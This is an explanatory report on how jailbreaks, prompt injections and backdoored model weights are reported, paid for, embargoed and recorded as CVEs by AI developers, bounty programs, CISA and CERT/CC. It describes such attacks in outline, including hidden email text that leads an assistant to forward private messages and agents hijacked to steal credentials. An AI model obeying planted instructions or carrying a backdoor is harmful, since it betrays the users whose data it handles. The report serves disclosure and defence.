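OpenAI gives outsiders the clearest place to report a flaw. In March 2026 it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, alongside its existing security bounty, for flaws that could cause harm but don't meet the usual definition of a vulnerability. OpenAI (2026) lists hidden text that hijacks a user's agent and leaks that user's information. The program also covers other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of the company's confidential information and ways to evade account bans. If a researcher picks the wrong program, staff can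 move the report to the other.

Jailbreaks remain outside that program, but OpenAI runs private bounties for some of them, such as those involving biological threats, and researchers must apply to take part. OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. This is a considerable change from 2025, when Piao and colleagues placed OpenAI among the companies that offered only a separate, unpaid channel for AI issues.

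Anthropic's arrangements are harder to follow. In May 2026 Anthropic closed its unpaid disclosure program on HackerOne to new reports and sent researchers to its paid bounty there. Its disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of its models and "content issues with model prompts and responses", but welcomes jailbreak reports by email. Anthropic also rules jailbreaks out of scope on the HackerOne bounty page, but gives a different email address for them there. Both addresses may well work, but an outsider can't tell which one the right team reads. The policy alone also doesn't make clear where the email attack belongs, since it uses a model's prompt but breaches a user's privacy.

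Anthropic runs additional programs for the most serious jailbreaks. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* rewards universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across many harmful requests, if they defeat the filters that guard its models. An earlier round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for one. In 2026, Anthropic added an unpaid program for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

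Google launched a reward program for its AI products in October 2025, covering attacks that make those products take harmful actions or leak data. It doesn't pay for jailbreak reports and relies on feedback buttons in its products to collect them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons for *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). One let them label an answer unsafe, but Google didn't acknowledge the report. Another led to a legal form with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had room to explain a technique that worked on hundreds of questions, which is what a developer would most need to know.

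Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in the argument. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and had trouble getting a response, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But their criticism of Google's buttons is easy to check. Their broader claim that researchers outside the bounties have no safe way to report jailbreaks for chemical or biological weapons seems slightly too strong, because in June 2025 Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a public form for universal jailbreaks concerning biological threats.

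### Triage, payment and the fix

Triage means deciding which reports are genuine and which are urgent. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a security report within three business days. Piao and colleagues found response times or similar commitments in 65% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 31% of those that did not.

The staff then try to reproduce the flaw. Because a model's answers vary, OpenAI accepts a prompt injection only if it works in at least half of the attempts. This threshold spares staff from investigating flukes, but it can also exclude attacks that would be useful to an attacker. An injection that works one time in ten would fall well short, yet an attacker who sent ten emails would have about a 65% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent. The attacker could raise that chance by sending ten thousand.

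Staff also have to find the real reports among a growing number of worthless machine-written ones, and clumsy filters can block real reports too. TechSpot reports that Apple's limit on submissions initially blocked a team with genuine discoveries.

Next the developer rates how severe the flaw is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers rate their own products, often against criteria that outsiders can't see, and have an incentive to play down a successful jailbreak. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has published a common scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. It would make companies' ratings easier to compare, but each company would still apply it to its own products.

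The reward depends partly on the flaw's severity rating. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programs with public reward information for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for conventional vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most conventional vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less. No company paid more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional vulnerability.

A developer may pay only a small reward for a report of a serious flaw and issue no public warning. ThreatCluster, a site that reposts security news, carried an account of researchers who hijacked three AI coding agents to steal passwords and access keys. Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent 9.4 on a ten-point severity scale and paid $100. Google paid $1,337. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first said that the problem was already known and that it couldn't reproduce it, then paid $500. None of the companies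 published a security advisory, so customers may not have learned that they had been exposed. This account is secondhand and covers only one case.

What counts as a fix also varies. For the email attack, the company might stop the assistant from sending messages without the user's approval, which would help even if the model still followed hidden instructions. For the coding agents, Anthropic updated the security advice in its documentation, leaving users to act on it. For a jailbreak, the developer may retrain the model or train a separate filter to recognize similar requests. Google says such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, because blocking one class is much easier than making a model resistant to the next one.

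Sometimes nothing visible happens. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, with partly redacted evidence that its model would give detailed instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from answering, since a record of known risks could later help someone prove negligence. That may be part of the reason, but ignoring a report gives a company little protection if the sender keeps a copy, and understaffing would explain the silence equally well.

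### When may the researcher publish?

A researcher who publishes a flaw warns customers, earns credit and puts pressure on a slow company, but also alerts attackers. The two sides therefore usually compromise on an embargo, a period in which the researcher stays silent while the company works on a fix.

Anthropic asks researchers to keep a vulnerability secret until it gives them written notice. It says that it supports their right to publish and wants only to agree on the timing, and that it will never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. If it announces the flaw, it will credit researchers who agree to be named. But the policy sets no deadline for the written notice, so a researcher who follows it could wait indefinitely to publish.

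In 2024 OpenAI had a similar rule for its security bounty and aimed to authorize publication within 90 days. By contrast, its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) allows OpenAI to tell third parties or the public about flaws it finds in other companies' software without the supplier's consent.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are stricter. Participants have to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it agrees to their release. They also leave it unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

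Some secrecy is sensible. Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it, and if they use it to help build a biological weapon, the damage could be enormous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves want full prompts and harmful answers to stay confidential. But they would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed, and they would exempt warnings to governments and other affected developers from confidentiality. That exemption seems especially hard to oppose, because if a jailbreak still works on a competitor's model, that is as good a reason to tell the competitor as to keep it from the public.

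Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak to Anthropic without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and report it elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the program after the US government reportedly cut off access to its Claude Fable 5 model within days of release, over the model's cyber capabilities. Being more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones may also be partly justified, because defenders can patch software against a new attack but can't do the same for people exposed to a new disease.

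### The legal risks to researchers

Testing someone else's system can be illegal even if the tester means well. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, and companies can sue under it as well as ask for a prosecution. Britain's Computer Misuse Act creates similar offenses. Typing strange questions into one's own chatbot account is very different from hacking. The email attack is closer to hacking because it extracts data, and the researcher would be in a much stronger legal position if she tested it on two of her own mailboxes rather than a stranger's.

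The second American law is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. It could affect a researcher who gets around a control to examine a product's code. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's refusal to answer counts as a lock. There is an exemption for good-faith security research, but in October 2024 the Librarian of Congress rejected a proposed exemption for research into bias and similar problems in generative AI.

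Researchers who work carefully are unlikely to be prosecuted. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it may not protect someone who studies whether a chatbot gives racist answers, because that isn't obviously security research.

The more common danger is losing an account. Developers' usage policies prohibit attempts to get harmful output, so a person who tests for jailbreaks usually breaks the rules. The developer can then ban her without going to court or giving a reason. It may not know that it has banned a researcher, since her prompts look much like a criminal's. A ban could harm an academic halfway through a study more than a threatening letter would, because she couldn't collect the rest of her data.

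A safe harbor is meant to reduce these risks. In it, a company promises not to take legal or account action against researchers who follow stated rules in good faith. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. At those rates, about 54 of the 168 policies they collected included a safe harbor, so roughly four-fifths of the 264 companies offered none.

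The promises also vary in strength. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who try in good faith to follow its disclosure policy, but it reserves the right to decide who qualifies and makes no promise about their accounts. A bigger problem is that the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks, but they can't be sure the safe harbor covers the work needed to find them. OpenAI went further in 2024 by extending its safe harbor to research on model issues that followed its rules.

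No company can fully protect a researcher from legal action, because it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or another company from suing. This matters when a test passes through several suppliers' systems. In the email example, the model's developer might welcome the research, but the email provider might treat it as an intrusion.

### Proposals for a stronger safe harbor

Two years before they released FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues set out a fuller version in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked developers for a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith research that followed the developer's disclosure rules, and a technical commitment not to suspend researchers' accounts for it.

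Account protection is the harder promise to keep, because anyone caught asking about explosives could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, approve researchers in advance, and giving people whose accounts had been suspended a fair and transparent appeal. Advance approval would make it easy for the developer's staff to recognize legitimate testers, but it would favor those with an institution behind them. The appeal is therefore important for independent researchers, who find many jailbreaks.

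A larger group led by Longpre expanded the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for the people who submit them. Developers would run disclosure programs that covered safety and bias as well as security, and would protect researchers who took part. A shared system would send each report to every company the flaw affected. They argued that a developer's own staff and the evaluators it invites are too few and too similar to find all the flaws that millions of users will encounter.

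Developers have adopted some of this, though it is hard to tell how much the papers influenced them. OpenAI now pays for reports of some flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities, and Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks from anyone. HackerOne has a separate safe harbor for AI research that companies can adopt alongside its standard one. When Anthropic closed its old disclosure program in May 2026, HackerOne's record listed the standard safe harbor as adopted, but the entry for the AI one was blank. The blank entry doesn't mean Anthropic refused the AI safe harbor, but it gives researchers no commitment to rely on. Developers seem to have made the least progress on protecting researchers' accounts.

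Developers have good reasons to limit testing. A researcher who floods a live service with requests can slow it down for customers, and one who exploits a flaw further than necessary may expose their data. Anthropic therefore asks researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it, to stay out of other people's accounts and to keep none of the data they come across. These conditions are reasonable, and Longpre's proposals include similar ones. Vague conditions are a bigger problem. Piao and colleagues quote a policy banning any action that could "potentially harm" the company's language models, which might cover almost any serious test.

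### What the July 2026 joint guide recommends

Governments have also given advice. On July 15, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* with Japan's computer emergency response center and the Dutch and British national cyber security centers. The guide is for software makers and online service providers in general, and its recommendations are not legally binding.

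The agencies want every supplier to publish a disclosure policy that is open to the public, covers as many systems as possible and states clearly what researchers mustn't do. They recommend replying within a set time, such as two or three business days, and keeping reports separate from customer support, where staff might overlook them. They also advise suppliers to offer a safe harbor. In the agencies' sample wording, the supplier treats good-faith research under its policy as authorized, promises not to take or recommend legal action, and agrees to make the authorization known if someone else sues. The last promise would help when a test touches several companies' systems, although it wouldn't bind the company that sued.

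CISA and its partners oppose secrecy more firmly than most AI developers do. They tell suppliers to avoid blanket restrictions such as NDAs and not to fix vulnerabilities without disclosing them. They also tell companies that hire an outside bounty platform to check that its rules don't impose an NDA. They accept embargoes, but say suppliers should set a time frame and adjust it with the researcher. The agencies doubt that long embargoes make people safer, because attackers may find the same flaw on their own and each additional party that knows about it makes a leak more likely.

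If this advice applied to private jailbreak bounties, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to rewrite the terms of theirs. Whether it applies is debatable, because the agencies define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in software, hardware or configuration and don't discuss jailbreaks or model behavior. A developer could follow every recommendation for its website and apps and still forbid outsiders from discussing the flaws they find in its models.

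Some of the guide also needs adapting for AI. The agencies list repeatedly accessing a system among the activities that a supplier may want to prohibit. That makes sense for someone who has broken into a server and has no need to go back. But a researcher who wants to know whether a prompt injection works half the time has to try it repeatedly, so a company that copied the prohibition unchanged would forbid the test that OpenAI requires.

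## Which AI flaws get a public vulnerability record?

A flaw usually qualifies for a public record if it is in the software around a model, but not if it is in the model's own behavior. Tampered weights are a borderline case. The main public list is CVE, whose identifiers let suppliers, customers and researchers refer to the same vulnerability. Participation is voluntary, and the CVE Program's rules bind only the organizations that join. An organization that repeatedly breaks them can lose the right to issue identifiers.

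### How a flaw becomes a CVE record

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is the only sponsor of the CVE program, and MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, runs it. CISA's contract with MITRE nearly expired in April 2025, and some experts began to doubt that the US government should be in charge of a list the whole world relies on. A year later, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's vulnerability coordination, said the funding was secure but declined to give details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

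CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organizations that may assign identifiers within an agreed scope, handle most of the daily work. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) reported that there were more than 530 CNAs in August 2026. Many are suppliers that cover their own products, and others are research groups, bug bounty companies or national response teams.

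Suppose a researcher finds that a library for loading models runs code hidden in a model file. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, require her to contact first the CNA whose scope fits best, usually the supplier. That CNA decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if it is, can reserve an identifier while the supplier works on a fix. Once the CNA makes the identifier public, it has 72 hours to publish the record, which must name at least one affected product and normally the type of flaw.

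The supplier can't always block an identifier. If the flaw is already public and the CNA refuses to assign an identifier, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organization that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root considers the flaw a vulnerability, it must find another CNA to assign the identifier within a further 72 hours. The replacement is often a CNA of last resort, which handles cases outside the other CNAs' scope.

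The program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, to read secret data, alter it or put a system out of action. A broader second part of the definition covers any conditions or behaviors that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how broadly to interpret that second part.

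Published records also go into the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST. NIST staff have traditionally added a severity score and standardized data on the affected products, work the agency calls enrichment. A company's scanning software can use the product data to check whether the company has the vulnerable version.

### The dispute over models

In October 2024 the CVE Program (2024) held a workshop on new rules that made CVE assignment independent of technology. The presenters summarized the change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" The current rules still forbid CNAs to decide a case solely on the basis that the product is AI, but a CNA must still decide whether a model's misbehavior is a vulnerability.

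Nvidia's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. A model's weights are a static file that does nothing until a program loads it, so Nvidia would assign the CVE to the program. It compares a model to a database behind a badly written website. If an attacker enters database commands in the site's search box and extracts private data, the fault lies with the website for passing the commands on, because the database worked as designed.

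Nvidia would ask two questions before giving a model a CVE. Has the model failed at its intended job in a way that breaches security? And would an identifier help users of this particular model fix it, or only repeat something true of every model? Nvidia answers no to both in nearly every case:

- An attacker who copies a model by questioning it is exploiting a service that allowed unlimited queries or revealed too much in its answers.
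- An attacker who extracts training data is exploiting the way models normally learn, and the operator should add protections around the model.
- A jailbreak succeeds because the application didn't detect or limit the hostile request.
- Code that runs when a model loads is the fault of the file format or the loading library.

Nvidia sees a possible exception in deliberate poisoning, where an attacker plants a backdoor through the training data. The poisoned weights are a single identifiable set that other models don't share, so a CVE might help. Even then, Nvidia thinks checking where a model came from would often work better.

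The argument is persuasive for jailbreaks in general, but weaker for leaked training data. A record saying that one model can be jailbroken would also be true of its competitors, and it would give customers no fix to install. But if one release of an open-weight model recites a working password when asked a certain question, the flaw is specific to that release and the developer can publish a corrected one. An identifier would then tell people which download to delete. Nvidia would instead have every application filter the password from the model's output, even though the password came from the model.

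Under Nvidia's proposal, most of the hundreds of models it publishes would not receive CVEs, but the company also makes much of the software that would continue to receive them.

The argument for giving models CVEs starts from users' need to know when a model is unsafe. Jerry Gamblin, a vulnerability researcher, told a CVE forum in July 2026 that the program exists to solve a naming problem, and a bad model needs a name as much as a bad library does. The small company in the running example needs to find out that the model behind its customer-service agent contains a backdoor, whether it came from poisoned data, a stolen account or a dishonest fine-tuner. Signatures and checks of origin could have helped before the download, but they won't alert a company that is already running the model. Many companies have software that checks for new CVEs, but few have anything comparable for models.

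The program's rules partly support this view. Under them, a CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should assign an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. In practice, it would be difficult to list every model fine-tuned from the flawed one as affected. Still, the case for an identifier seems strong whenever one particular set of weights is bad and users can replace it, which is a wider exception than Nvidia's.

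The program's specialists were divided too. Its AI Working Group surveyed members on whether they would assign a CVE in specific cases. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for January 22 describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". The group was also still clarifying basic terms, such as the difference between a model and a system.

By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organizations that release AI products. It concentrated on prompt injection and on deserialization bugs, which can make pickle files dangerous to open. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in applications rather than in models, which is close to Nvidia's position. Members discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. Either would be only advice, and CNAs would still have to follow the operational rules.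 The August 2026 rules don't mention prompt injection, jailbreaks or model weights in the parts that cover what counts as a vulnerability and when to assign an identifier, so CNAs have to use their own judgment.

### What OpenAI's policy leaves out

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, and its November 20 policy for that role (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with model behavior. OpenAI also generally won't reserve an identifier for a "server-side" issue, meaning a flaw on its own machines. It won't assign one for a misconfiguration or for a fix that only adds another layer of defense. The policy covers only flaws discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so a flaw that its own security team finds may never get a record under it.

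The OpenAI flaws that get a CVE are mainly serious, exploitable ones in software the company distributes, such as a program that runs on the customer's computer. This makes sense because customers have to update such a program themselves, and they can learn from a CVE that they need to. Only OpenAI can patch its servers, and once it does, every customer has the fix.

But if a flaw exposed their conversations for a month, customers might want to change any passwords those conversations contained or warn their own clients. The CNA rules recommend publishing a flaw and assigning it an identifier when anyone besides the supplier needs to act or assess a risk. A serious leak from a hosted model seems to meet that test even after the supplier has repaired it.

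The rules also offer a way around a policy like OpenAI's, because a CNA that announces in advance that it won't assign a CVE ID counts as having refused. A researcher who publishes details of a flaw in OpenAI's servers could then ask a Root to decide whether it should get a record. That doesn't help while she is under an embargo, and by the time the embargo ends, OpenAI may have changed the server, leaving outsiders unable to test for the flaw.

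CVE counts are therefore a poor way to compare AI developers. Suppose one company distributes an open-weight model with its own loading software, while a rival offers a model only through a website, and each has 20 serious flaws in a year. The first might have 20 CVE records and the second none, which could make the hosted model look safer. A short list for a hosted model may equally reflect good security or the company's policy on what to record.

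### Four cases

The rules leave room for disagreement in most of the cases that matter for AI, so the outcomes below are predictions.

**Unsafe file loading in a library** would almost certainly get a CVE, because it lets an attacker run code on someone's computer and the maintainers can publish a corrected version. The best argument against a CVE would be that the risk is already well known, since CNAs needn't treat a well-documented and widely known default setting as a vulnerability. That argument might work for a library that loads pickle files with a prominent warning, but not for the Diffusers library, whose flaws bypassed a safeguard against this kind of code. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share one identifier, and the record may mention only the library, so a company has to know that its product contains that library.

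An email assistant that forwards private messages after reading a hidden instruction would probably get a CVE if customers install it themselves. This kind of prompt injection plainly harms confidentiality, and the supplier can fix it in the application. The supplier gave the model access to the mailbox, so it is partly responsible, though it might blame the model for obeying the instruction. If five email assistants built on one model all have this problem and a safe design is possible, each should get its own CVE. If the assistant runs on the supplier's servers, whether it gets a CVE depends on the supplier's policy, and OpenAI generally would not assign one.

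**A jailbreak of a hosted model** probably wouldn't get a CVE record. Under the rules, CNAs are advised not to treat the bypassing of an "inherently imperfect" detection method as a vulnerability. That rule seems to have been written for ordinary security tools, but a filter that tries to recognize dangerous requests fits the description well. Specific bugs in the method are an exception, so the case for a CVE would be much better if a programming mistake made the filter ignore everything after the first thousand words. Someone could also argue that a jailbreak violates a security policy, the developer's ban on helping with cyberattacks. The definition of a vulnerability is probably broad enough for that argument, but a supplier that has excluded jailbreaks in advance is unlikely to accept it.

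**The backdoored weights** are the hardest case. CNAs must not assign a CVE to general-purpose malicious code, so the script in the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter release wouldn't qualify. They may assign one to a product that somebody has modified to be malicious, and the rules list backdoors as an example. If an intruder took over an honest fine-tuner's account and replaced the weights, a CVE seems more likely than not. If the fine-tuner planted the backdoor, a CNA could see the model as a corrupted copy of the base model or as malicious from the start. A CVE is less likely in the second view because the model looks more like malware.

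It is also unclear who would create the record. A fine-tuner known only by an account name is very unlikely to be a CNA. The request could go to a security company that assigns identifiers to flaws it discovers, or to a CNA of last resort. Either could at least identify the model by its repository and exact version.

### How many CVEs concern AI?

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: unrelated to AI, AI supply chain, and adversarial AI. The system used an actor-critic pattern, in which one component proposes an answer and another criticizes it. It then matched the adversarial records to NIST's list of attacks on machine learning. Maugeri presented the work at AISec, an academic workshop on AI and security.

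Only about 2,000 of the records, or 1.57%, were relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, such as bugs in libraries, and the rest involved attacks on AI itself. Records of these attacks have increased since 2024, but some of NIST's attack types hardly appear.

These proportions are consistent with the rules and Nvidia's argument, since traditional bugs fit the definition and model behavior often doesn't. The smaller number is quite uncertain, though. With 126,000 unrelated records, a system that wrongly labeled only half a percent of them as adversarial would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the study found. CVE descriptions are also often short, and Maugeri recommends using full advisories and other sources in future work. The study counts only the flaws people chose to record, and many flaws in hosted models never reach the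 list, so it can't show how often attackers exploit those models.

### Fewer details from the NVD

CVE records are less useful without the details NIST adds, but NIST couldn't keep up as submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025. According to The Hacker News (2026), since April 15, 2026, it has added these details automatically only if attackers are known to be exploiting the vulnerability, the federal government uses the software, or the software counts as critical under a US executive order, for example because it runs with special privileges. NIST marks the rest "Not Scheduled". Anyone can email NIST to ask it to add details to a particular record, but it doesn't promise to do so.

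None of the conditions is specific to AI. A popular machine-learning library may qualify because federal agencies use it, but a small library that converts model files for startups probably won't until attackers start exploiting it. SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software* (2026) reports that NIST then aims to enrich the record within a day. By that time, the users who most needed the warning may already have been attacked.

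NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. When a supplier is its own CNA, its rating may therefore be the only one in the database, which makes it harder to notice if the supplier has played down a flaw.

Even before the change, NIST had not added its details to much of the list. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, estimated that NIST had enriched about 14,000 of the CVEs numbered for 2025, or 32%. NIST reported enriching nearly 42,000 records during 2025, but that total presumably includes many from earlier years, so both figures can be right. NIST has since moved its backlog from before March 2026 to "Not Scheduled", except for vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting.

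Companies can buy the missing data elsewhere, and CNAs can include more of it in the original record. Without it, a scanner that relies on the NVD may fail to connect a vulnerable library with the AI product that contains it. The arrangement may change again, because NIST asked for advice on modernizing the database in August 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* proposes four structural changes in reply.

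### Reports written by machines

AI systems have also become good at finding vulnerabilities, mostly in software unrelated to AI. A bug that Claude finds in a printer driver, for example, is a flaw in the driver, not in Claude. But the same people often have to check both reports of flaws in AI systems and reports of flaws that AI systems find.

At first the main problem was worthless reports. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free data-transfer tool built into many kinds of devices, ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. He hoped that without a reward, people would send fewer worthless AI-written reports. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub told a conference in August that such "AI slop" had filled the first four months of the year, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Since then most AI reports had been valid, she said, but the wrong ones had become harder to recognize. Fixing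 a supposed bug could be quicker than finding out whether it was real.

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE forum on July 30. The notes published by the CVE Program (2026) describe tenfold or larger increases in reports, with many duplicates, false alarms and long, polished submissions that turned out to be wrong. Several participants mentioned burnout. Others said AI saved them time drafting records and reproducing bugs, and a few had noticed no real change. The organizers treated their survey as a trial run, and people with more reports than they could handle were probably more likely to attend, so the answers don't show how a typical maintainer is coping.

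The number of published records has grown. There were 48,171 CVEs in 2025, and in February 2026 FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecast about 50,000 for that year. By September 18 the 2026 total had passed 67,000, with one projection of 96,000 by the end of December, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). AI is one cause, and another is that more CNAs are looking for vulnerabilities and writing them up.

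Far more vulnerabilities may never appear on the list. Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to its strongest model for finding security bugs, in a program called Glasswing. Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That is nearly twice as many as all the CVEs published in the first eight and a half months of the year. The figure warrants some caution because Anthropic sells the models and based the figure on a survey of its partners. Many of the bugs may be in private or unreleased software, which normally doesn't qualify for a CVE.

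In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects bug reports straight from its model, without human review. Only projects that opt in receive them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). That seems fair for a well-staffed project that wants to hear about bugs early, but a lone volunteer who opts in is agreeing to do all the checking.

Some CNAs have responded to the volume by putting several vulnerabilities in one record. This saves them time, but it causes trouble for customers whose tools track each vulnerability separately and makes CVE counts even less reliable. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for September 2, the board planned to turn its recommendation of one vulnerability per identifier into a requirement.

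People inside the program disagree about whether it can keep up. Cerkovnik said it "will find a way to scale", while Katie Noble, a board member who leads Intel's response to product vulnerabilities, doubted that it could. On September 22 CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records, but set no targets or deadlines. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) quotes a consultant who expects little to change for businesses in the short term.

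The pressure matters for AI flaws because some of them are unusually slow to check. Testers may need dozens of attempts to measure how often a prompt injection works. A backdoored model from an anonymous account has no clear owner, so it may end up with a CNA of last resort. Daniel Larson of CISA told the July forum that these CNAs were already struggling with incomplete reports about projects that nobody clearly owns.

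### AI companies as numbering authorities

In summer 2026 the program gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status for vulnerabilities that their models find in other organizations' software. This is separate from OpenAI's existing role of assigning identifiers for its own products. The trial lasts six months and ends with a formal review, probably in early 2027, after which the program could extend, change or drop it.

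The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets stricter conditions than other CNAs face. Participants must provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. They must also check for duplicates, notify the supplier before publishing, and propose a fix where feasible. They can't assign the identifier if the supplier is a CNA, and they normally have to work with another CNA if the supplier's security policy names that CNA.

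Many small open-source projects have no such arrangement. In that case, the AI company must tell the maintainer that they can get an identifier from any CNA they choose. If no CNA has assigned one after 72 hours, the AI company can assign the identifier and publish the record itself.

Three days is very little time for a volunteer who may be on holiday, and there may be no fix yet. The conditions require a documented disclosure process for more serious vulnerabilities and instruct participants to avoid exposing users unnecessarily. But they set no minimum embargo, so a maintainer's protection depends heavily on how long OpenAI and Anthropic choose to wait, although long embargoes carry risks too.

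Other participants in the CVE Program raised concerns about scope, duplicate findings and who gets the credit. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August 19, the board decided to have a small group examine these concerns and recommend changes if necessary. It also reaffirmed that the trial operates within the existing CNA rules. The trial's conditions do not require OpenAI or Anthropic to record more of the flaws in their own models.

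## Who coordinates when one flaw affects many companies?

The person who found the flaw usually has to coordinate the response. Coordination centers can take over, and two in the United States accept reports about AI products: the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Developers also exchange some information privately. As of December 2026, nearly all of this is voluntary, and a developer that receives a report generally has no duty to tell competitors whose products have the same flaw.

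Suppose the researcher who hijacked an email assistant with an invisible line of text tries the same line on four rival assistants, and it works on three. All these products share the weakness that prompt injection exploits. She now has four companies to tell, each with its own reporting form and rules on publishing. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that filling out the forms to notify a dozen organizations could take a day or more. If she gives up after the first company, it may fix its product and announce the fix, which would show attackers what to try on the other three.

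When the flaw is in a software library, one maintainer can fix it, but thousands of products may contain that library, and neither the maintainer nor the researcher who found the flaw has a list of them.

### What a coordination center does

CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the coordinator's job to repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing more to do and no one else to tell. Since 2020 CERT/CC has worked through VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), a website where reporters, suppliers and its own staff discuss a case.

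A case starts with CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, which asks for the product and version, a technical description, the conditions an attack requires and the tools the researcher used. She can give a pseudonym. CERT/CC shares her contact details with suppliers and credits her in anything it publishes, unless she asks it not to. In 2024 CERT/CC told users to expect a response within three days. When deciding whether to take on a report, it considers whether the case involves several suppliers, whether a neutral mediator would help and whether the reporter wants to stay anonymous. The first two considerations would support taking on the email attack.

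The staff then work out which other products have the flaw. For the email attack, they could ask the makers of similar assistants to test the hidden line. For a library, they would look for products that contain it, which is much easier when suppliers publish a bill of materials. According to CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions*, a supplier needs a VINCE account to see the report and join the discussion. A startup that ignores the invitation may therefore learn about the flaw at the same time as attackers.

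Everyone involved also has to agree on when to publish. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the goal is for the agency, the suppliers and the reporter to disclose at the same time. This prevents one company's announcement from exposing another's customers, but somebody has to decide how long to wait for the slowest supplier. When the embargo ends, the center publishes an advisory covering the affected products, with CVE identifiers if the flaw qualifies.

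Neither center can make a supplier cooperate this way. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a law under which the Secretary of Homeland Security "may" develop procedures for coordinating disclosures. The law permits this work but doesn't require any company to take part. A coordinator's main leverage is that the flaw may be published.

A center can still do a lot for companies that want help. The July 2026 joint guide advises suppliers they can use an outside coordinator such as CISA to supplement or replace their own disclosure program, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026). That would be an easy improvement for the 96 AI companies that Piao and colleagues found had no reporting channel.

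### Two places to report

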